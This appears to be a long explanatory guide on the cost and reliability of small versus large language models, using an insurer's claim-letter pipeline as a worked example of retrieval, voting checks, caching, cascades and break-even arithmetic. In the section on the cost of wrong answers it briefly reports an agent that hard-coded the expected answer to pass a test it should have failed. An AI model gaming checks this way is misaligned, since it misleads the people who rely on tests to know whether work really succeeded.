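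Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts and estimated that they can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used a different method and estimates about 3.6 bits. At 2 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain.

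Small models still miss many facts in Wikipedia because a fact must appear many times in training for a model to store it efficiently, and obscure facts may appear only a few times. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity falls to about 1 bit per parameter.

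A wrong answer doesn't prove the model lacks the fact, though. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts a model hasn't stored from those it has stored but can't recall. They gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it supply the missing name or date. If it succeeded in most attempts, they counted the fact as stored. Then they asked about the same fact in ordinary questions.

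By this test, Gemma 3 1B had not stored 85 percent of the facts, and Gemma 3 27B had not stored 23 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95 percent, but without reasoning they couldn't reliably recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored. Asking a model to think carefully is therefore more likely to produce a fact from a frontier model than from a very small one, which probably hasn't stored it.

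### Putting the facts into the prompt

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt. The model can then read the answer instead of recalling it. With search and other tools, models answer nearly all the questions in *SimpleQA Verified*.

Researchers disagree about how well small models use what a search finds. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. When given passages that contained the answer, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 14.6 percent of the questions it had previously got wrong, and it failed on 41.6 percent of those it had previously got right. Most of its failed replies had nothing to do with the passage, and another 24 percent were refusals to answer.

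These figures probably understate what small models can do. Pandey chose each passage because it contained the answer's words, so a passage for a question about Jutland might mention Denmark without mentioning Jutland. The scoring program also rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. Accepting those and partial matches would raise the 14.6 percent to about 21. The Qwen models were from 2024 and were heavily compressed.

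Small models did better with a larger collection and a stronger search system. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, passages retrieved from up to 264 million web pages. On one test, retrieval from the smallest collection, of 22 million pages, let each model correctly answer 16 to 21 percent of the questions it had got wrong without retrieval. With twice as many pages, the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one did with the original collection. The 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models made the best use of passages containing the answer, and the 14-billion one did worse.

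Some recent small models also stick closely to the text they receive. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its model, Gemma 4 E4B, made claims unsupported by the supplied text about as rarely as a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gemma 3n E4B, an earlier model of the same class, made such claims about twice as often. Changing the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

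A small model may refuse to answer even when it has the right passage. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) tested six open models on questions about intelligence reports, giving them passages that contained the answers. Qwen3-8B scored highest for correctness, but the small models refused far more often than the mid-sized ones. The insurer should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers, since a refusal can trigger another search or send the letter to a clerk.

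A refusal is also safer than a guess when the model has no passage. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 16 percent of questions right and gave a wrong answer to 26 percent of the rest. GPT-5 got 39 percent right but gave a wrong answer to 81 percent of the rest. Because Haiku often declines to answer, software can more easily tell when to search.

The insurer can avoid much of the difficulty by searching with code. If a letter includes a policy number, a database can return the exact policy, and the prompt needs only the clauses on water damage.

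### How errors accumulate over a long task

Suppose an agent handles a whole insurance claim by reading the letter, finding the policy, checking the cover, requesting a repair estimate and preparing a payment. If it gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. With 50 steps, 98 percent reliability per step gives a 36 percent chance of success, and 99.5 percent reliability gives 78 percent.

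Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance on a task of about 138 steps. A difference of 1.5 points on a short test can therefore mean a fourfold difference in the length of task a model can complete. This applies only when later steps depend on earlier ones. If the insurer's model reads 50 separate letters with 98 percent reliability, it will get about 49 right.

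Sinha and colleagues tested models on long tasks that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but larger ones stayed accurate for much longer. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If it had been 99 percent reliable on every turn, it would have had an 86 percent chance.

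Reliability fell as the task went on, partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because the models' earlier mistakes led to new ones. When the researchers inserted errors into earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models are from 2025, but newer small models still trail larger ones on long tasks, as GPT-5.4 Mini trailed GPT-5.5 on *SkillsBench*.

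### When checks stop errors from accumulating

A check between steps can stop one mistake from spoiling the steps that follow. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used relatively small models without built-in reasoning to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves.

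A separate call to the model makes each move. It sees only what it needs for that move, so earlier mistakes and a long history can't mislead it. The system discards replies with warning signs such as a broken format and samples the rest until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

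If the model gets each step right with probability p = 0.98, requiring a lead of two votes raises that to 99.96 percent. The chance of completing 50 steps then rises from 36 to 98 percent. This takes about 2.1 times as many calls.

Meyerson and colleagues' main condition is that, at every step, the right answer must be likely to come up and no wrong answer may be more likely. Someone must also have already divided the task into small steps. Towers of Hanoi suits the method because every move is about equally easy. *LEAD* (2026) applied step-by-step voting to another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, which has a few much harder moves. On those moves, the models kept giving the same wrong answer, and more votes didn't help.

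Real tasks can have hard steps too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes evidence that agents' failures cluster at particular stages. The insurer should find out where its agent usually fails and put an independent check there, such as looking up the policy number in the database. The check has to come before any step that is hard to undo, such as making a payment.

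### Long prompts and many rules

The same arithmetic applies to instructions. If a model follows each of 20 rules 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it follows all 20 in 67 percent of replies. At 99.5 percent per rule, it follows all 20 in 90 percent. A small model can therefore follow any single rule almost as reliably as a large one but produce far more replies with at least one error.

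Length itself can lower accuracy. In the running-total test, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even when the researchers had corrected every earlier answer. Extra material can also distract a model from what it already knows. Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.5 percent with no passages and 12.5 percent with them, even though Pandey had told it that it could ignore unhelpful ones.

Erdogan and Can, in *Learning to Teach for Test-Time Reasoning*, found a similar effect with a 0.5-billion-parameter model they had trained to solve arithmetic puzzles. A short strategy written by Claude raised its accuracy by 1.0 point, while adding worked examples lowered it by 3.6. These results are weak because the test had only 50 puzzles.

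The insurer can measure the effect on its own letters by testing the model with 5, 10 and 20 rules and recording how often it follows each one. If the model follows a rule in the short prompt but not in the long one, the wording is probably fine and the prompt has too many rules. Code can enforce the rules that are easy to check automatically, such as the date format, and a second model call can handle some of the others.

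### Running out of tokens before answering

Developers usually limit how many tokens a reply may contain, and on many services the model's reasoning counts toward the limit. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the limit gives no answer, so a scoring program marks the reply wrong. If 10 percent of letters need more reasoning than the limit allows, no prompt can raise accuracy above 90 percent.

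This is easy to mistake for bad reasoning. For example, most of the answers that GEPA fixed for DeepSeek V4 Flash on competition mathematics had been blank for this reason. A limit that suits a model's low effort setting can be far too small for its high one.

Most services report why a reply ended, so the insurer can count the replies that hit the token limit and rerun them with a higher limit. If the model then answers correctly, the limit was the problem. If it keeps repeating itself or trying the same failed approach, more tokens won't help, and the insurer needs an easier task or a stronger model. Turning reasoning off avoids the limit but loses the benefits of reasoning on multi-step work.

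### Which models gain most from help

Some experiments found that small models gained most from help, and others found that large ones did. Part of the disagreement comes from how gains are measured. Ning and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models gain most from a larger document collection, because they need the fewest extra documents to catch up with the next size. But the number they need depends on how far ahead the next size is. Measured in points, the smallest model gained most on all three tests. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its score rose by 11.9 points when the collection grew twelvefold, compared with 8.7 for the largest model. Its normalized gain was lower, however, at 19 percent compared with 26 percent for the largest.

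It helps to separate the answers that help fixes from those it breaks. If S₀ is the share of answers that were right before, f is the share of wrong answers that the help fixes, and b is the share of right answers that it breaks, then:

gain = (1 − S₀) × f − S₀ × b

A model gains only if it has enough wrong answers to fix and enough ability to use the help. Weak models have plenty of the first and strong models plenty of the second, so models in the middle might gain most. Pandey's results with passages that contained the answer fit this pattern:

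| Model size | Right before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 billion | 1.3% | 0% | 100% | −1.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 10.0% | 57.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 12.8% | 45.6% | 4.9 |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 14.6% | 41.6% | 4.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model fixed a larger share of its wrong answers than the 3-billion-parameter model did, and broke a smaller share of its right ones. Its net gain was still slightly smaller because it had more right answers to lose, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

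Other results also suggest that a model can have room to improve and still gain little from prompting. Erdogan and Can's small model got 45 percent of its attempts wrong, but no prompt-writing method they tried added more than about 3 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed most tasks but gained little from Skills. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, had little room to improve on school mathematics.

A strong model can still gain a lot if the task is hard enough, as GPT-5.5 did from Skills, because room to improve depends on the task as well as the model.

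The claim that very weak models gain little is less certain. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), models with only 30 million parameters benefited most from retrieval, and the benefit largely leveled off by 3 billion parameters. *NanoKnow* (2026) also found that smaller models improved more when given a passage containing the answer, though it measured improvement relative to their low starting scores. Perhaps using a relevant passage takes much less ability than following a procedure for an hour's work, so the minimum ability needed to benefit depends on the kind of help. Testing this hypothesis would require giving models of many sizes both easy-to-use and demanding help on the same tasks.

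The insurer can test the help on its old letters and count how many answers it fixes and how many it breaks. If the model made many mistakes and the help fixes few of them, the insurer should try simpler help before paying for a larger model.

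## Counting the full cost

Long prompts, extra reasoning, repeated calls and checks all reduce the savings from using a small model, so the insurer needs to know the cost per correct answer as well as the price per token.

### From token prices to the cost of a correct answer

Providers charge one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens, currently about five times as much. Output includes the model's reasoning, even when the customer never sees it. With prices in dollars per million tokens, one call costs:

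c = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Let k be the number of calls per request, v the cost of checking an answer, F the one-time cost of writing and testing the prompt, N the number of requests that the prompt serves, and p the share of requests the system gets right. Then:

cost per correct answer = (k × c + v + F/N) / p

Dividing by p spreads the cost of the failures over the successes. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a single problem, dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. The calculation assumes that the user can recognize a correct answer and that the model can produce one.

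Someone has to handle the requests that the model never gets right. Erol and colleagues estimated the cost per problem if a user always chose the cheaper of a model and a paid human expert. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the expected cost was $15.33 with Llama 3.1 8B and $2.03 with o3-mini. Llama's tokens were cheaper, but it left far more problems for the expert.

List prices can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine tasks. In 21.8 percent of comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run, in one case 28 times more. In a later version of the study, the share is about one in three.

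Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, measured the cost per correct answer on the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics competition, with each model at its default effort setting:

| Model | Correct | Average cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer | Most expensive attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 | $0.53 |
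| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 | $1.99 |

Fable's most expensive attempt cost 19 times as much as its median one, so a few test calls can give a poor estimate of the total cost.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50, the same prices OpenAI listed for GPT-6 Luna in September.

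The token counts and the build cost in this example are illustrative. Suppose the insurer's large model reads 500 tokens per letter and writes 300. The small model reads 3,000, because its prompt contains a glossary and solved examples, and writes 800, because it reasons at greater length. Each letter then costs:

large model: 500 × $8/1,000,000 + 300 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.0160

small model: 3,000 × $0.10/1,000,000 + 800 × $0.50/1,000,000 = $0.0007

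The small model's tokens are 80 times cheaper, but it uses nearly five times as many, so each letter is about 23 times cheaper. Taking a vote over five samples raises the small model's cost to $0.0035.

If the prompt cost $200 to build, the insurer recovers that after this many letters:

break-even = $200 / (large model's cost per letter − small model's cost per letter)

The table repeats the calculation for cheaper large models and for older prices.

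| Large model's prices | Small model's prices | Break-even, one sample | Break-even, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 and $40 (Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra) | $0.10 and $0.50 | 13,100 | 16,000 |
| $4 and $20 (Claude Opus 5.5) | $0.10 and $0.50 | 27,400 | 44,400 |
| $2 and $10 (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol) | $0.10 and $0.50 | 60,600 | 400,000 |
| $5 and $25 | $0.20 and $1.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026) | 23,700 | 91,000 |

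The right baseline for measuring savings is the cheapest model that would do the job without the new prompt. If Sonnet 5.5 is good enough, replacing it with five samples from Haiku saves only a twentieth of a cent per letter.

Volume matters just as much. An insurer with 500 letters a day recovers $200 in under four weeks at the top row's prices, but one with 20 a day needs nearly two years and will probably have changed models by then. The full cost may also exceed $200 after counting the time spent labeling examples and retesting the prompt whenever the model changes.

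### Caching repeated text

Most of the small model's 3,000 input tokens are the same for every letter. Prompt caching lets the provider process them once and reuse the result. Two prompts with the same opening need the same calculations up to the point where they differ, because later tokens don't affect earlier ones. The insurer should therefore put its instructions and glossary first and the letter last. A date or customer name at the top would stop the provider from reusing anything after it.

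Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price with Haiku 5.5 and a fortieth with Fable 5.2. Five-minute storage saves money after one reuse, and one-hour storage after two. If letters arrive ten minutes apart, five-minute storage costs more than not storing the text.

Suppose 2,500 of the 3,000 tokens are fixed. Reading them from the cache lowers the small model's cost from $0.0007 to about $0.0005 per letter. Caching saves more on the large model. Adding the same 2,500 tokens to Fable's prompt would cost $0.02 per letter at the normal price, but only $0.0005 from the cache. In the earlier example, the glossary raised the large model's accuracy from 92 to 94 percent, and caching would let the insurer buy that improvement cheaply. Providers may not cache short prompts,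 so the insurer should check its usage records to confirm it received the discount.

### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If the first call has s input tokens and each step adds d more, the total input over n calls is:

n × s + d × n(n − 1)/2

With s = 5,000 and d = 2,000, ten calls use 140,000 input tokens and 40 calls use 1.76 million, almost 13 times as many. At Haiku's prices, the input for 40 calls costs about 18 cents without caching and 3 cents with it. As *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, caching reduces the bill but not the number of tokens that the model processes. Haiku also becomes five times more expensive for any request with more than 100,000 input tokens, including cached tokens, and this agent would exceed that threshold on its 49th call.

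*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs for eight frontier models that each attempted 500 real software problems four times. The tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost at every stage, despite its low price per token.

Spending more did not reliably bring better results. Among four runs of the same model on the same problem, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average. Accuracy leveled off at intermediate costs. In the expensive runs, agents opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. The models' estimates of their own token use were also too low, so a hard spending limit is safer than asking the agent for an estimate.

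Turning reasoning off can make an agent more expensive. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort setting, the model made 21.5 calls on average with reasoning off and 5.4 at the low setting. Running it with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much. High effort can also be wasteful. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Starting low and raising the effort only after a failed check did at least as well as always using the highest setting, and cost less with most of the commercial models. That result depends on a reliable check.

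### Why shorter Skills did not save money

Because agents read so much text, Xu and Wu tested whether shortening their written procedures, called Skills, would save money, in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (July 2026). They ran each of 40 *SkillsBench* tasks three times in every condition. They shortened the Skills with a program that kept some of the original sentences, with a language model that rewrote them, and by loading only part of the material. The last column divides the cost per task by the success rate.

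| Skill and model | Skill length in tokens | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 26.7% | $0.0078 | $0.029 |
| Original, GPT-5.4-mini | 4,550 | 42.5% | $0.0062 | $0.015 |
| Shortened by a program, GPT-5.4-mini | 3,566 | 44.2% | $0.0066 | $0.015 |
| Rewritten as plain text, GPT-5.4-mini | 2,785 | 37.5% | $0.0066 | $0.018 |
| Rewritten under headings, GPT-5.4-mini | 2,981 | 29.2% | $0.0075 | $0.026 |
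| Partly loaded, GPT-5.4-mini | 2,080 | 34.2% | $0.0071 | $0.021 |
| Original, GPT-5.5 | 4,550 | 64.2% | $0.0406 | $0.063 |

No shortened version of the Skill was cheaper on average than the original. Most of the tokens came from the agent's work, such as reading files and command output. The Skill came near the start of the conversation, so the provider could cache it, and 95 percent of all input tokens qualified for the cached price. Where that price is a tenth of the normal one, removing 2,000 cached tokens saves as much per call as removing 200 uncached ones, and a few extra steps by the agent can easily cancel out that saving.

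The small cost differences may be due to chance, since the program's version was cheaper than the original on 22 tasks and more expensive on 18. The lower success rates of the rewritten Skills are also uncertain, because none of those differences remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, these results don't justify paying $5.40 to rewrite the 40 Skills.

The original Skill halved the small model's cost per completed task, because the agent completed more tasks and spent no more on each. GPT-5.5 cost about four times as much per completed task as GPT-5.4-mini with the same Skill, but it also completed tasks that the small model might never finish, however often it tried. GPT-5.5 used slightly fewer tokens, so counting tokens alone would have hidden the price difference.

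The insurer's one-call task is different because its fixed prompt makes up most of the input. But halving the 2,500 fixed tokens would save only $1.25 per 100,000 letters with caching, or $12.50 without it, so the insurer has little reason to remove a useful definition from the prompt.

### Waiting time

Most of the waiting time usually comes from the output, which the model writes one token at a time:

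time = time to process the input + output tokens / tokens per second

*Small Models Have Arrived* (French-Owen, 2026), a developer's account of using GPT-5.6 Luna, reports a speed of about 100 tokens per second. At that speed, the insurer's small model takes 8 seconds to write its 800 tokens. A large model that writes 300 tokens would finish sooner if it ran at 38 tokens per second or faster. Five samples can run at the same time with little added delay, but five calls that each need the previous answer take about five times as long as one.

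Delay costs money when someone is waiting. If a clerk's time costs $60 an hour, five extra seconds cost about 8 cents, more than a hundred times the cost of generating the letter with the small model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the normal output speed for double the price, but has no such option for Haiku.

The insurer can save money by accepting a delay when nobody is waiting, as with letters that arrive in the evening and can wait until morning. Anthropic halves its token prices for work sent in batches. OpenAI takes 30 percent off eligible Luna requests if it has up to two hours to finish them, and 40 percent off if it has up to eight.

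### Running a model locally

On a computer the user already owns, each extra token costs only electricity, as Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, notes. A user who buys a machine for the purpose also has to recover its price:

cost per million tokens = (hardware cost per hour + electricity cost per hour) / millions of tokens per hour

If, for example, a $4,000 machine lasts three years, draws 200 watts and runs all the time, the hardware costs about 15 cents an hour and the electricity, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs 3 cents. At 50 tokens per second, a million output tokens cost about $1.01, twice the price of Haiku's output. Electricity accounts for 17 cents of that. If the machine is busy only a tenth of the time, the cost per million tokens rises to about $8.60.

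Faster software can reverse the result. Mane ran the same model on the same machine in three ways and found that usable speed varied roughly tenfold. At 500 tokens per second, the fully used machine in the example produces a million tokens for 10 cents. The calculation leaves out input processing and staff time for maintenance. At current prices, running a model locally mainly makes sense for users who keep their hardware busy, already own it, or need to keep their data on site.

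### Why bills rise while prices fall

The price of a given level of performance has dropped quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, examined six benchmarks and found that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI is unsure whether they will last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

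In recent months, prices have fallen faster for small models than for large ones. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 percent, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, three weeks after its launch. GPT-6 Luna launched in September at half that input price and less than half that output price. The price of OpenAI's largest model fell by only 20 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

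Total spending has risen anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 percent since 2023, while an index of spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. A bill is the product of three things:

bill = number of requests × tokens per request × price per token

If a company replaces a chat with an agent that uses 1,200 times as many tokens, it still pays 120 times as much after a 90 percent price cut. Lower prices also make new uses affordable. French-Owen had models build a personalized news site, which cost about $1 with earlier models and 10 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. A company that would run that once a week at a dollar might run it every morning at ten cents.

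The average price companies pay also depends on which models they choose. In September, Fortune (2026) cited data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. The share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September, so part of the recent drop in price probably came from businesses switching to cheaper models.

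A change of contract can raise a bill even if usage stays the same. The software company Pylon expected its annual Anthropic bill to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million because, with more than 150 users, it would have to move from a plan that included usage to one that charged for every token (Murphy, 2026, *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t*).

### The cost of a wrong answer

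Errors can cost far more than tokens. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add up the expected cost of a request in dollars:

total cost = token cost + price of delay × seconds + price of an error × chance of an error + price of no answer × chance of no answer

The price of an error is the most the user would pay to avoid one. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis. They take an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and calculate that roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. The true figure would be higher, because this counts only legal payouts and not the harm to patients.

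For two models, the price of an error at which they cost the same is:

break-even price of an error = (difference in cost per request) / (difference in error rate)

The insurer's small model gets 88 percent of records right with the glossary, and its large model gets 92 percent with a plain prompt. The small model saves $0.0153 per letter, so it is cheaper overall only if a wrong record costs less than 38 cents. If correcting a record takes a clerk one minute at $60 an hour, each error costs $1. Over 100,000 letters, the small model would save $1,530 in tokens but add $4,000 in correction costs.

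Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organizations automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model available. Their advice holds when the accuracy gap is large or errors are expensive. If better prompting narrowed the insurer's gap from 4 points to 1, the break-even price of an error would rise to $1.53, and the small model would be cheaper even with the clerk's corrections included. With no gap, the small model would be cheaper whatever an error cost, as long as both models made the same kinds of mistakes.

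Having a person check every answer is often too expensive. If a clerk spends 30 seconds reading each record, the check costs 50 cents, about 700 times the small model's token cost. Automatic checks are cheaper, but they can pass bad work. Mane gave an agent a coding task in which an honest attempt should have failed the test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using models from the same family, the agent hard-coded the expected answer and passed. The cost of a retry system should therefore include the errors its check misses.

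The insurer can estimate the cost of each kind of mistake separately. A wrong damage category may take a clerk a minute to fix, while a wrong date could lead the insurer to reject a valid claim and then face a complaint or a lawsuit. An "unknown" in either field takes only the clerk's time. A small model that returns "unknown" more often but rarely gets a date wrong could be cheaper overall than one with a higher accuracy score.

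## Choosing between prompting, routing, fine-tuning and a newer model

With its glossary, the insurer's small model fills in 88 percent of records correctly, compared with 92 percent for the large model with a plain prompt. If 88 percent isn't enough and more prompting no longer helps, the insurer can send some letters to a larger model, fine-tune the small one on old claims, or replace it with a newer one. It makes sense to run the cheap experiments first:

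1. Run the large model on the same test letters and count how many of the small model's errors it fixes. If it fixes few, the problem is probably in the instructions, the missing facts or the answer key, and a bigger model won't solve it.
2. Try the newest small models and a mid-priced one, with both a plain prompt and the current one. This takes an afternoon.
3. Look for a signal that separates the small model's wrong answers from its right ones. If there is one, send the doubtful letters to the large model.
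4. If there isn't, consider fine-tuning, provided that the volume is high, the task rarely changes and thousands of labeled examples exist.
5. Otherwise, use the larger model for everything and repeat step 2 when a new small model comes out.

Steps 3 and 4 require engineering, so the insurer should first estimate how many months the result will stay in use.

### Routers and cascades

A router chooses a model before any model has answered, using a simple rule, such as sending letters longer than two pages to the large model, or a trained classifier. It has to predict from the question alone whether the small model will succeed. A cascade has more information because it runs the small model on every request and checks the answer, then escalates doubtful cases to the large model. However, an escalated request requires calls to both models and takes longer.

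Some companies route by the kind of work instead of its difficulty. Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* describes a fine-tuned 20-billion-parameter model that sorts each customer request into one of up to 200 topics and passes it to the right part of the system. Salesforce reports that this takes about 26 milliseconds, compared with 1,446 for a general frontier model. A frontier model still does the multi-step reasoning.

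Let s be the small model's cost per request, L the large model's, and q the share of requests that go to the large model. Ignoring the cost of making the choice:

cost with a router = (1 − q)s + qL

cost with a cascade = s + qL

A cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only if s + qL is less than L, which means:

q < 1 − s/L

In the earlier cost example, a letter costs $0.0007 with the small model and $0.0160 with the large one, so a cascade saves money if it escalates fewer than about 96 percent of letters. If the larger model is Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $0.0040 per letter, the limit is about 83 percent. If the insurer also samples the small model five times to judge its confidence, the small model's cost rises to $0.0035 per letter and the limit falls to 12.5 percent, so an expensive confidence signal can cancel the saving.

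### What decides a cascade's accuracy

Suppose the cascade escalates 25 percent of the letters. The small model is right on 95 percent of those it keeps, and the large model is right on 80 percent of those it receives. Overall accuracy is:

0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 80 = 91.25 percent

The large model's 80 percent looks poor only because the escalated letters are hard. Since the small model is right on 88 percent of all letters, it must be right on just 67 percent of the escalated ones. The gain from a cascade is:

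gain = q × (large model's accuracy on escalated cases − small model's accuracy on the same cases)

Here that is 0.25 × (80 − 67), or 3.25 points, which closes four-fifths of the gap between the two models.

If the confidence signal is useless and the cascade escalates a random quarter of the letters, the small model is right on 88 percent of the letters it handles and the large model on 92 percent, so overall accuracy is 89 percent. The insurer pays the same amount but gains only 1 point. Random escalation closes a share q of the gap on average, so a signal is worth having only if it closes more.

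The last column of the table adds the $1 that a clerk's correction costs.

| System | Accuracy | Model cost per letter | Cost per letter with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 88% | $0.0007 | $0.121 |
| Large model | 92% | $0.0160 | $0.096 |
| Cascade, good signal | 91.25% | $0.0047 | $0.092 |
| Cascade, random signal | 89% | $0.0047 | $0.115 |

The good cascade is slightly cheaper than the large model, and the random one is much more expensive. But the insurer could give the large model the glossary, which raises its accuracy to 94 percent. With caching, that costs about $0.0165 per letter, or $0.077 including corrections, which is less than the good cascade costs. The cascade could also use the glossary for escalated letters, so the insurer should test both systems with it.

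### Finding a usable confidence signal

The best signals for escalating a request come from outside the model, such as a policy number that isn't in the database. An "unknown" in a required field is also a good reason to escalate. Where neither is available, the insurer can sample several answers and escalate when they disagree, which is called a self-consistency cascade. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues combine such cascades with solved examples chosen for each request. They argue that hand-written prompts are brittle and that fine-tuning takes days and commits the user to a fixed design. In their view, both methods slow down people who are still changing their system.

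Agreement fails as a signal when the small model makes the same mistake in every sample, because the cascade then keeps the wrong answer. The cascade may also escalate ambiguous letters that the large model can't resolve either. Escalation gains nothing if the large model does no better than the small one on the escalated letters.

To test a signal, the insurer can run both models on several hundred old letters, sort the letters by the small model's confidence, and calculate accuracy and cost at each cutoff. As with prompts, it should choose the cutoff on validation letters and measure the result on held-out ones.

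### From FrugalGPT to the evaluations of 2026

FrugalGPT, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, popularized cascades of commercial models. It queries models in a fixed order until a small trained model gives an answer a high enough score. The researchers reported matching GPT-4 at up to 98 percent lower cost. RouteLLM, which a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024, chooses between a weak and a strong model before either answers. The team trained it mainly on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. In some tests, it cut costs by more than half without lowering quality.

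Both projects measured savings mainly against always using the most expensive model. Later evaluations compare routers with one another and with other fixed choices of model. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) uses one framework to score ten methods, including FrugalGPT, RouteLLM and the commercial service OpenRouter, with and without regard to cost.

Using one model for every task can work about as well as routing. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) tested four open-source routers on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Without routing, the cheap model succeeded 54.3 percent of the time and the mid-priced one 81.0 percent. The most successful router, Aurelio, scored 81.3 percent, but it chose the mid-priced model 97 percent of the time. RouteLLM and LiteLLM scored 27 points lower, the same as the cheap model alone. Both were far cheaper than Aurelio, and LiteLLM's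 choices cost roughly a fiftieth as much.

The fourth router, from the vLLM project, sent 36 percent of the work to the cheap model, 44 percent to the mid-priced one and 20 percent to the strongest. It scored 73.0 percent. If the strongest model did only as well as the mid-priced one, assigning the work at random in those proportions would have scored about 71 percent. The router therefore seems to have been poor at identifying hard tasks.

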